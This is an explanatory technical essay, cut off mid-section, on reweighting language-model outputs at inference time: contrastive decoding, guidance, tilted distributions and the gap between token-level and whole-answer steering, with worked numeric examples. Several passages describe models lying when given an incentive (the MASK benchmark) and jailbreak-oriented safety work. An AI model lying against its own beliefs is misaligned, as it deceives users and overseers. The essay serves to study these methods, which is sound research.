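# How far reweighting a language model's outputs at inference time can go as a safety measure

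## Reweighting a model's output: terms and origins

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one to add to the text. Distribution steering is a family of methods that change these probabilities while the model runs. They compare the model's probabilities with a second set, called the reference distribution, and move them towards or away from it. They don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Researchers have tried these methods against toxic language, copied text and false statements. The methods are attractive for safety because they might make a model more honest, or tie its answers more closely to evidence, without the expense of retraining.

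### From logits to text

Suppose a model has to continue the words "The capital of Washington State is" and its vocabulary has only three tokens. (Real vocabularies have tens of thousands or more.) The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

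| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 67% |
| Olympia | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Tacoma | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but the question comes from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), whose method is described below. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding five to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of one point always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

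A decoding rule then chooses the token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the usual rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, here Seattle. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens; with k = 2, it drops Tacoma and rescales the other two probabilities to 73% and 27%. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p; with p = 0.9, that set is the same two tokens. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises Seattle's probability to 87%.

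All these rules trim, sharpen or flatten the probabilities the model has already computed, so Seattle, the wrong answer, remains the most probable candidate under each of them. Once the model has produced "Seattle", the logits for later tokens depend on it, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer. A reference distribution adds a second signal, which can change the order of the candidates.

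### What a reference distribution does

A smaller model might score the same three tokens at 2.0, 0.0 and 0.0, which gives Seattle 79% and the other two 11% each. Both models favour Seattle, but the larger one gives Olympia a logit one point higher than the smaller one. To steer away from the smaller model, one subtracts its logits from the larger model's, multiplies the difference by a number called the guidance strength, and adds the result to the larger model's logits. At strength 1, Seattle and Olympia tie at 47%. At strength 2, Olympia leads with 71%.

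Combining the two models produced the right answer even though both gave the wrong one a higher probability. But the calculation didn't check which answer was correct. If the smaller model had assigned too low a probability to Tacoma instead of Olympia, the same calculation would have raised Tacoma. The method helps only when the difference between the two distributions happens to correlate with the desired quality, and much of the dispute over these methods is about how often it does.

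The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the common measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability under the first to its probability under the second. It is zero when the distributions match and large when the first often produces tokens that are nearly impossible under the second. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. The order of the distributions matters. In the example, the divergence of the larger model from the smaller is about 0.08 nats, and the divergence of the smaller from the larger is about 0.06 nats.

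### Choosing a reference

Most methods use a reference that is expected to show the fault more strongly, and shift the output away from it. This is contrastive decoding in the broad sense. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used a weaker model of the same family as the reference, such as a 125-million-parameter model for a 13-billion-parameter one. They reasoned that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's would remove those habits. They found that a model built on simple counts of word sequences made a poor reference because it makes too many errors to isolate the faults the larger model shares.

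The subtraction does damage where the weak model is right, as it is about many things. After the fragment "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the raw score, which measures only the difference between the models, was almost zero. In another context, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, yet the token received the highest raw score because the small model gave it an even lower probability. Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint, which excludes any token whose probability under the large model is below a set fraction (a tenth in their case) of the top token's probability.

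The reference can also be the same model with a different input. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the reference is the model without the supplied document. This raises the weight of tokens that the document makes more probable and lowers the weight of those the model would have written anyway. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the question but gave the reference a "reverse" prompt that invites harmful answers. For this prompt they tried random words, a prompt with its key words swapped for their opposites, and a prompt rewritten by hand, which generally worked best.

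Chuang and colleagues contrasted the outputs of different layers within one model. A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and provisional token probabilities can be read from an early layer. In their illustration, Seattle scores high in all the layers while Olympia gains only in the later ones, so contrasting a late layer with an early one favours Olympia. For each token, they choose the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. In a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, they saw that predictions for names and dates were still changing in the last layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. They took this as a sign that factual knowledge enters late. That is a hypothesis about how the model works, and it needs evidence beyond a higher test score.

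A trusted model serves the opposite purpose, as a reference to stay close to. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from reciting copyrighted books. They trained a small 1.8-billion-parameter model only on openly licensed text, then let a larger model depart from it by no more than a fixed amount of KL divergence, set by the user. The two models must divide text into the same tokens to be compared token by token, so He and colleagues built the small model with the larger model's vocabulary. They also devised a variant that compares single bytes.

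Steering towards a trusted model ends at that model's own output. Suppose the trusted model gives Seattle, Olympia and Tacoma logits of 0, 2 and 0. Moving the first model's logits halfway towards these puts Olympia at 55%, and moving them all the way gives the trusted model's own 79%. The worst outcome is therefore an answer as poor as the trusted model would have given, which may be quite poor if that model is small. Steering away from a reference has no such end point, and the method doesn't indicate where to stop. In the earlier example, a guidance strength of 5 puts Olympia at 98%.

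Some methods use both directions at once. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained one small model on toxic online comments, the "anti-expert", and another on harmless comments from the same source, the "expert". They then added the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's to the logits of a third, larger model. Both small models had learned the style of online comments, so the subtraction largely cancelled that style and left a cleaner signal of toxicity.

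### How it differs from other ways of changing a model's behaviour

Distribution steering sits among several older and newer techniques, and what separates them is the thing each one changes and the access it requires.

| Technique | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | Permission to send text |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | The weights or a provider's training service, plus data and computing power |
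| Activation steering | The model's internal states while it runs | The weights and the code that runs them |
| Distribution steering | The probabilities of the next tokens | Logits or probabilities at every step, and a reference |
| Output filter | Which finished text reaches the user | The finished text |

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts techniques that need no training into input, internal and output methods. It places output methods among those that work only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because few companies provide full logits. Partial access can be enough, however. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which at the time revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The company that runs a model can always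 steer it this way, but someone who can see only finished text cannot.

The categories also overlap in places. Zhong and colleagues use a prompt as their reference but intervene in the logits. Chuang and colleagues alter only the output, but they have to read the model's internal layers to do it. Liu and colleagues leave the main model's weights alone but still have to fine-tune their small models. This training can be brief, since about 650 toxic comments and three minutes on one graphics processor gave a usable result.

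### Factual accuracy, honesty and grounding

Steering can improve an answer in one respect and worsen it in another, so it matters which respect a test measures. Factual accuracy is agreement between a model's output and the world. Honesty is agreement between the output and the model's beliefs, as far as anyone can measure them. Grounding is agreement between the output and the document or image the model was given. A hallucination is a confident statement that neither the supplied evidence nor the facts support.

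The literature makes the same distinctions in slightly different words. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own picture of the world. By that definition, even an ignorant system can always be honest, though it needs knowledge to be accurate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a source in the context, which may be fiction. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) counts a statement as a violation of honesty only if it is an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at that moment, in a setting that calls for faithful reporting. Omissions, hints and misplaced confidence do not count.

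Belief is the difficult term to define. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a belief as an answer the model gives consistently. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral words, add two indirect questions when the answer is a yes or no, and count the answer as a belief only if the replies agree. They then put the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and record a lie if the model's answer differs from its belief. Their "accuracy" compares the belief with the truth, so a model can score as accurate while it lies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where no such measurement works. Distribution steering complicates the measurement because the answers used to identify a belief are also model output. If the steering is on during the neutral questions,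 it can shift the measured belief along with the statement.

One case pulls all three properties apart. A user supplies a document which says that the capital of Washington State is Tacoma, and asks what the capital is. Without the document the model consistently answers Olympia. With it, the model answers Tacoma, although neutral questions show that its belief has not changed. The answer is grounded, inaccurate and dishonest. (Had the user asked what the document says, "Tacoma" would have been accurate and honest as well, and had the document changed the model's belief, the answer would have been an honest mistake.)

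Tests of grounding reward this behaviour. Shi and colleagues used a set of questions in which the test's makers had replaced the correct name in each document with a random one, and they scored the replacement as the right answer. This is a sound way to test whether a model reads its documents. In their opening example, however, the document correctly lists Argentina's three football World Cups, while the model is out of date and still answers "Two". Steering the model towards the document corrects that answer, but the same operation would mislead it in the Tacoma case.

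### Origins

The mathematics predates current language models. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed combining several models, or "experts", by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one, so that any single expert can make an outcome very unlikely. One expert might check that the tenses in a sentence agree, another that subject and verb agree in number. Averaging the experts would weaken these constraints. Hinton noted that statisticians had long averaged opinions on a logarithmic scale, which is nearly equivalent, but training the experts together was new. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, explained the training more fully. In 2021, Liu and colleagues used the product and divided by an expert in toxic text. Two further approaches appeared in 2022. Li and colleagues contrasted a large language model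 with a small one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one image generator to work both with and without a label, then exaggerated the difference between the two, which somewhat reduced the variety of the images. The two approaches converged in 2023, when Shi and colleagues applied the contrast to supplied documents and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the image technique to text. It needs no special training there because a language model can run without its prompt. They also allowed a "negative prompt", a description of what to move away from.

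### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far these methods can go, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A derivation shows which distribution a formula produces from a given reference. A proof can bound how far the steered output differs from a trusted model's, but it does not establish that the model deserves trust. Experiments give scores for particular models on particular tests. A replication with controls can then show whether the gain came from the comparison with the reference or from a side effect, such as sharper sampling or a tuned setting. Re-evaluation can reveal harm on tasks the inventors did not test. Adversarial tests show how the method performs when someone is trying to make it fail, and audits check whether the underlying fault remains after the model's answers improve.

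The experiments also concentrate on certain goals and on smaller, older models. Of the 27 papers on training-free methods that Si and colleagues reviewed, 22 targeted unsafe output or jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), while truthfulness received far less attention. Only about half of the methods had been tested on models with more than roughly 12 billion parameters. Most of the experiments on distribution steering used open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, many of them released in 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

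## The formulas: products of experts, guidance and tilted distributions

Most methods of distribution steering raise two or more distributions to powers, multiply them, and rescale the result to sum to one. Researchers have arrived at this expression by combining models, strengthening a prompt, and maximising a reward with a penalty for diverging from the original model. The derivations are short and specify exactly which distribution each method targets.

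### The weighted product

Take two distributions over the next token, p and r, and two numbers a and b. The weighted product of experts gives each token x the probability

q(x) = p(x)^a × r(x)^b / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)^a × r(x)^b over all tokens. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiplications and the product into a sum:

log q(x) = a log p(x) + b log r(x) − log Z.

Since Z is the same for every token, and a logit is a log-probability plus a constant, a program only has to multiply each model's logits by its weight, add the results and apply softmax. In the Seattle example, steering at strength 1 doubled the larger model's logits and subtracted the smaller model's, so it was a product with weights 2 and −1.

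Hinton pointed out that a product of distributions can be sharper than every distribution that goes into it, while an average cannot. Suppose p gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and r gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The average is 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The product with both weights set to 1 is about 0.26, 0.72 and 0.03, which is more concentrated than either p or r. An expert in a product can also put a lot of probability on wrong outputs, as long as the other experts' errors fall on different ones.

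Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, showed what the product optimises. Write KL(q‖p) for the KL divergence of q from p. They looked for the q that makes a × KL(q‖p) + b × KL(q‖r) as small as possible. When a and b sum to one, this quantity equals KL(q‖product) − log Z, as one can check by writing out the logarithms. Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the minimum is at q = product. (When the weights have some other positive sum, the same argument works after dividing both by that sum.)

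The argument requires only that the weights have a positive sum, so individual weights can be negative. A negative b penalises closeness to r, so q moves away from r, and Dekoninck and colleagues used negative weights for this purpose. If the weights sum to zero, the term that spreads probability over several tokens disappears, and the best q puts all its probability on the token with the largest ratio p/r. The raw score of Li and colleagues has weights of 1 and −1. They searched for the text that maximised this score instead of sampling, and without a constraint that search can return nonsense.

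The order of the distributions inside the KL divergence also determines how experts are combined. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the divergence of q from the experts gives their product, while minimising the divergence of the experts from q gives their average. The paper calls the product "consensus-seeking" because it favours outputs to which every expert assigns high probability, and the product consistently beat averaging in the paper's text-generation tests. The result concerns positive weights, so it doesn't carry over to methods that push away from a reference by giving it a negative weight.

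### Guidance as a product with a negative weight

Let c be a prompt and w a continuation. A language model can supply both P(w|c), the probability of the continuation with the prompt, and P(w), its probability without. Sanchez and colleagues wanted text that points back strongly to its prompt, and started from the distribution

P(w) × P(c|w)^γ, rescaled to sum to one.

Here P(c|w) is the probability that the prompt was c, given the continuation. A classifier trained to guess prompts from texts would estimate this number, but Bayes' rule makes the training unnecessary:

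P(c|w) = P(w|c) × P(c) / P(w).

P(c) is the same for every continuation, so it vanishes when the probabilities are rescaled. Substituting the rest gives

P(w) × [P(w|c) / P(w)]^γ = P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1).

This is a weighted product with weights γ and 1 − γ. The ratio P(w|c)/P(w) is known as an implicit classifier because it takes the place of a separate classifier model. Setting γ to 0 ignores the prompt, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary prompted model. When γ is above 1, the weight on the unprompted model is negative.

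Papers write the exponent in different ways. The guidance strength s, the multiplier on the difference between the two sets of logits, is γ − 1. With p for the model's own distribution and r for the reference, guidance becomes

q ∝ p^(1+s) / r^s,

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". At strength 1 the new weights are p²/r, which Sanchez and colleagues would call γ = 2. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses the same formula with the letter β for the strength, and *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) traces the form to context-aware decoding, where r is the model without the supplied document.

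Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 without the document and 0.5 with it. The ratio is 2.5, so seeing the token makes it 2.5 times as likely that the document was in the prompt. At strength 1, the token's weight is 0.2 × 2.5² = 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25. The classifier in this calculation detects the document's influence but doesn't estimate whether the document is right.

Bayes' rule justifies only γ = 1. Dekoninck and colleagues objected that researchers had introduced other exponents ad hoc and that these no longer have a clear probabilistic meaning. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, state that several implicit classifiers may be multiplied together only if the conditions they detect are independent of one another given the text. At γ = 2 the formula multiplies in the same classifier twice, which counts one piece of evidence as two independent ones. A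 user may still want the extra emphasis this gives.

*CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, gives a test of whether steering will favour the right token. The test uses each token's gap, which is its logit under the model minus its logit under the reference. Steering at strength s changes the log-odds between tokens A and B by s times A's gap minus B's gap, so it can lower a correct token's odds against a wrong one even when the correct token's gap is positive, if the wrong token's gap is larger.

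Part of the effect of guidance doesn't depend on the reference. If r gives every token the same probability, dividing by it changes nothing, so only p² is left. This is the same as sampling from p at a temperature of 0.5, which would turn probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 into about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02.

### Reward, penalty and the tilted distribution

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward, R(x), which scores each output. Maximising the average reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so they subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model p. The aim is then to find the q that maximises

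(average of R under q) − β × KL(q‖p),

where β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is the tilted distribution

t(x) = p(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z.

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves this in a few lines. For any q, writing out the divergence from t gives

KL(q‖t) = KL(q‖p) − (average of R under q)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

(average of R under q) − β × KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β × KL(q‖t).

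The left side is the quantity to maximise. On the right, β log Z is fixed, and the divergence is zero when q = t and positive otherwise, so t is the only maximiser.

In the Seattle example, the larger model gave Seattle, Olympia and Tacoma logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the reward is 1 for Olympia and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the tilt adds one point to Olympia's logit, and Seattle and Olympia tie at 47%. Halving β adds two points instead, which raises Olympia to 71%. Subtracting the smaller model at strengths 1 and 2 gave the same probabilities, because the two models' logits differed only on Olympia, by one point.

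The match is general. Guidance can take the form

p^(1+s) / r^s = p × exp(s × log(p/r)),

so it is a tilted distribution whose reward is log(p/r) and whose penalty is 1/s. Steering away from a small model rewards tokens for being more probable under the large model than under the small one. If the designer wanted true statements, log(p/r) is a stand-in for truth, and the tilt optimises the stand-in.

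This reward is also unusual because it has no upper limit. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty of β = 1, no token's probability can grow by more than a factor of e, about 2.7, but the ratio p/r can reach thousands or millions when r is close to zero.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, ran the derivation in reverse. If training has already produced the tilted distribution for one value of β, then the logarithm of the trained model's probability over the starting model's is R/β, up to a constant. One can therefore compute the result of a different penalty, β/λ, without retraining:

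q ∝ (starting model)^(1−λ) × (trained model)^λ.

Setting λ = 2 halves the penalty and again gives p²/r, where p is the trained model and r is the starting model. This result holds exactly only if training has reached the optimum, which real training only approximates. It also concerns whole answers, so applying it one token at a time is a further approximation.

To illustrate the effect, Liu, Guo and colleagues asked Zephyr-7b, an open-weight chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the model gave instructions. At λ = 1/6, it declined to condone crime, then gave a general overview. At λ = 1, it advised against the idea. At λ = 10, it still warned the user, but words ran together and the sentence started to become incoherent. This is one example rather than a measurement, but the breakdown occurred at a λ above 1.

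### Interpolation and extrapolation

When the weights on p and r are positive and sum to one, the product interpolates between the two distributions. The log-odds between any two tokens are then a weighted average of their log-odds under p and under r. So if both distributions rank one token above another, every interpolation does too.

Interpolation keeps the odds of one token against another between their values under p and r, but a single token's probability can fall outside that range. Suppose p gives three tokens probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10, and r gives them 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. Halfway between p and r, the third token is the most likely, at 35%, because each distribution gives the other's most likely token a probability of only 0.01. Interpolation can promote a compromise token in this way when the models disagree sharply, but it can't raise a token above one that both models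 rate as more likely.

A negative weight removes that protection. Guidance at any strength above zero extrapolates past p, away from r, so the resulting odds can lie far outside the range of both. In image generation, the formula can even stop defining a distribution. Dai and Du show this for bell curves with the same centre. At strength 1, p²/r has a finite total only if the variance of p is less than twice that of r. If r is narrower than this allows, p²/r grows without limit away from the centre. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the method of Liu, Guo and colleagues to image generators, likewise warns that λ above 1 can produce an invalid covariance matrix (the table of numbers that describes a bell curve's spread in several dimensions).

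With a finite vocabulary, softmax always returns valid probabilities for the next token, so no such error message appears. The corresponding fault, a reference that gives some token far too low a probability, shows up only as a strange choice of token.

### Two worked examples

In the first example, p and r disagree about the leading token. All the steered results use a guidance strength of 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
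|---|---|---|---|
| Model, p | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reference, r | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| p²/r before rescaling | 1.25 | 0.229 | 0.1 |
| Guided result | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Halfway interpolation | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The model gives A a slightly higher probability than B, while the reference gives B a much higher probability than A. Guidance turns the model's small gap in favour of A into a large one. A's probability ends up higher than in either original distribution, and B's ends up lower than in either. C falls from 10% to 6%, even though both distributions give it the same probability, because A's gain increases the total by which every weight is divided. A designer would want this result if the reference does favour wrong answers.

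In the second example, the two distributions are almost identical.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, p | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Reference, r | 0.6 | 0.399999 | 0.000001 |
| p²/r before rescaling | 0.6 | 0.398 | 1 |
| Guided result | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Halfway interpolation | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.00003 |

Token C has a probability of one in a thousand under the model, and guidance makes it the most probable token, at about 50%. C is hundreds of times less likely than A under both distributions, but guidance raises its probability because it is a thousand times less likely under the reference than under the model. At strength 2, C would have a probability of 99.9%. Interpolation gives it about three in a hundred thousand, which is between its probabilities under the two original distributions.

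The size of the difference between p and r doesn't predict how far the guided result will be from p. In the first example, the KL divergence of p from r is 0.23 nats, and the guided result is 0.19 nats from p. In the second, p is only 0.006 nats from r, yet the guided result is about 2.8 nats from p. Small errors in tiny probabilities have little effect on a model's ordinary output, because those tokens almost never appear. Dividing by r can make these errors determine the guided result, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are many tokens for which this could happen.

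### The plausibility constraint

Li and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability, so the cut-off in the second example is 0.06. This removes token C, at 0.001, and rescaling the other two gives 0.60 and 0.40, almost exactly the original distribution. In the first example the cut-off is 0.05, so all three tokens stay and guidance works as before. In logits, the rule keeps tokens no more than 2.3 points below the top token.

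The constraint also preserves the model's top choice when the model is very confident. Once the top token's probability exceeds about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so only one candidate remains and the contrast has no effect. In Li and colleagues' example, this keeps "orn" as the continuation of "unic".

The choice of formula affects how much the constraint is needed. "NetMessage", which had the highest raw score, had a probability of about 3 × 10^−9 under the large model and 8 × 10^−14 under the small one. In the form p²/r, the extra factor of p would reduce its weight to about 0.0001. At strength 2, however, its weight would be about 4, whereas a token to which both models gave probability 1 would get a weight of only 1.

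The constraint depends only on p, so it doesn't limit how much guidance boosts the tokens that pass it. Suppose p is 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07, and r is 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001. The third token clears the cut-off of 0.06, and guidance at strength 1 raises its probability from 7% to 98%. Sometimes this is the desired result. In Li and colleagues' main illustration, the correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1 under the large model, and the contrast selected it. A wrong year with the same two probabilities would have received the same boost. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but also removes correct answers with low probability under the model, which are the ones steering is supposed to recover. Context-aware decoding has no such constraint, as *Reading the Finetuning Prior* notes.

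### Extrapolating to a larger model

Subtracting a small model's logits from a large model's can make the large model more accurate. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains this by proving that, under two assumptions, the subtraction gives the output of an even larger model that nobody has trained.

They begin with a contrastive logit, for each token, of

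L(large) − L(small)/T,

where T is a temperature applied to the small model. The first assumption is that T is greater than 1. The second is that each token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. Rearranging the expression gives

(1 − 1/T) × [L(large) + (L(large) − L(small)) / (T − 1)].

The expression in square brackets starts at the large model's logit and continues in the direction from the small model's logit to the large model's. If the logits lie on a straight line, the expression equals the logit of a bigger model further along that line. The factor in front only flattens that bigger model's probabilities somewhat. The expression in brackets is also the guidance formula with a strength of 1/(T − 1).

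The size of the hypothetical model follows from the same line. At T = 2, it is larger than the large model by the same factor that the large model is larger than the small one. Chang and colleagues used Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, for which the theorem gives a model of about 680 billion. At T = 4 it gives about 32 billion. At T = 1.33, another value they tried, it gives more than six quadrillion, and it is hard to believe that the straight lines hold that far. As T approaches 1, the size grows without limit. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments with T at 1 or 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments.

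The straight-line assumption also explains a characteristic error, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. The small model already knows this, so the logit for "Bees" barely rises with size. Only the large model has worked out that "Invertebrates" is also possible, so that logit rises steeply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Bees" goes from 5 to 5.5 and "Invertebrates" from 0 to 3. The large model prefers "Bees" by about twelve to one. At strength 1 the two tie at 6, and at strength 2 "Invertebrates" leads by 9 to 6.5. A real larger model would presumably go on preferring "Bees", because the curve for "Invertebrates" would level off. (The answer is also a poor one, since the clues describe something that flies and many invertebrates can't.)

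To correct this, Chang and colleagues replaced the straight lines with curves that level off, fitted to the probabilities from several model sizes. They then fine-tuned the small model so that the usual subtraction would give the end point of each curve, and compared the result with ordinary contrastive decoding on Pythia 6.9B. The table shows perplexity, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. A perfect score is 1.

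| Test | Pythia 6.9B alone | Contrastive decoding | Levelling curves | Pythia 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| QASC, question and relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |

The two rows for QASC, a question-answering test, are the best evidence for the explanation because both use the same questions. Without the facts in the prompt, contrastive decoding helps and the curves add nothing. With the facts, the answers become easier, and contrastive decoding gains almost nothing while the curves gain a lot, as obvious blindness predicts. CommonsenseQA fits the explanation less well, since ordinary contrastive decoding already improves perplexity greatly there, although accuracy rises only from 65.8% to 67.1%. Chang and colleagues chose the best temperature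 for each task and kept only questions whose right answer was among the model's top 20 tokens, so the figures show the methods under favourable conditions. Contrastive decoding improved factual accuracy much less on models from the OPT family than on Pythia. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that the straight-line assumption fits OPT less well. That is plausible, but they inferred the shape of the lines from the final scores.

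### What the difference between the distributions measures

The derivations prove that, for a given p, r and strength, the steered model's output distribution maximizes expected log(p/r) minus a KL penalty. But they don't establish whether log(p/r) is related to truth, which depends on how p and r came to differ.

| Model, p | Reference, r | What a high p/r indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a document | Same model without it | The document made the token more likely |
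| Large model | Small model | The token becomes more likely with size |
| Model with an ordinary prompt | Same model with a harmful prompt | The token suits the ordinary prompt better |
| Fine-tuned model | Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning made the token more likely |

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* deliberately uses the last row. It applies the guidance formula to a narrowly fine-tuned model, subtracts the original model, and recovers the fine-tuning content word for word. The arithmetic that is supposed to bring out facts brings out whatever the training added, and would do so equally well if the additions were false.

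Subtracting a small model from a large one also amplifies accidental differences between them. Chang and colleagues give the example of two models trained on different text, where the small one favours mentioning Biden over Trump much more strongly than the large one does. Subtracting the small model pushes the output towards Trump, and could produce the false statement that Trump was president throughout 2020–2024. This is a reason to use two models from the same family, trained on the same data.

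*EpiCoDe* (2025) makes the condition for success more exact. It treats each model's logit as the logit of an ideal model plus an error. Steering at strength s then leaves an error of

(1 + s) × (error of the strong model) − s × (error of the weak model).

Suppose the weak model's errors are typically twice as large as the strong model's, and s = 1. If the two models always err in the same direction and proportion, the errors cancel completely. If their errors are unrelated, the typical error grows to about 2.8 times that of the strong model alone. Whenever the correlation between the errors is below 0.875, the steered logits are typically further from the ideal than the unsteered ones. Estimating this correlation requires questions with known answers, because the logits alone don't show how much of each value is error.

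## Why steering each token does not steer the whole answer as intended

The formulas for products, guidance and tilted distributions apply to any set of outputs, including the set of all complete answers. Designers usually have complete answers in mind, because a reward for a quality such as truthfulness scores a finished answer. But no program can list every possible answer and rescale their probabilities, so decoders apply the formula to the next token, rescale over the vocabulary, pick a token and repeat. For answers longer than one token, this produces a different distribution from applying the formula to complete answers, and the difference can be large.

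### A worked example

Suppose two experts each give the first token a 0.6 probability of being X and a 0.4 probability of being Y. After X, the first expert gives c a probability of 0.99 and d 0.01, while the second gives c 0.01 and d 0.99. After Y, both give e a probability of 1. The aim is to sample from the product of their distributions, with both weights set to 1.

| Answer | First expert | Second expert | Whole-answer product | Token-level product |
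|---|---|---|---|---|
| X c | 0.594 | 0.006 | 2% | 35% |
| X d | 0.006 | 0.594 | 2% | 35% |
| Y e | 0.4 | 0.4 | 96% | 31% |

The true product picks Y 96% of the time, but the token-level product picks it only 31% of the time. At the first token, X has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and Y has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the decoder is more likely to pick X. After X, c and d each have a weight of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Dividing these weights by their sum, 0.0198, gives each answer a probability of 50%, even though one of the experts nearly rules it out. After Y, the weights already sum to 1, so rescaling doesn't change them.

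An answer's probability under token-level steering is its whole-answer weight divided by the rescaling sum from each step. These sums depend on the text so far, so they can differ between answers and don't generally cancel out. A low sum means that the experts disagree about the next token or that both spread their probability over many tokens, and token-level steering discards this information.

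A hard rule is an extreme case, an expert that gives every answer a weight of one or zero. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes decoders that must write JSON, a data format with nested braces. Such a decoder blocks any token that would immediately break the format, but it can keep opening braces until it runs out of room to close them. Rewards can cause a similar problem. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on partial answers leads to a different policy for each length of text, whereas the designer wanted one policy for full answers.

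Guidance distorts the result in another way, because its reference has a negative weight. At strength 1, the rescaling sum is the total of p²/r, where p is the model's probability for each token and r is the reference's. This sum is never below 1 and grows as the model and the reference diverge. Suppose both split the first token evenly between X and Y and differ only after X, where the model gives tokens c and d probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The sum after X is about 5.3, so whole-answer guidance picks X 84% of the time. Token-level guidance picks X 50% of the time, because its choice of the first token doesn't depend on differences that appear later.

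That can be an advantage. In the earlier example where guidance promoted a token with a probability of one in a thousand, that token accounted for half of the rescaling sum, which was about 2, so exact whole-answer guidance would also have made the text leading up to this faulty choice more likely.

### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues showed the gap in GPT-2, an old and small model. They looked for completions that were probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions with a search guided by the token-level product, then scored each one in two ways. The token-level score multiplied the two prompts' next-token probabilities and rescaled at every token. The whole-string score multiplied the finished completion's probabilities under the two prompts and rescaled once.

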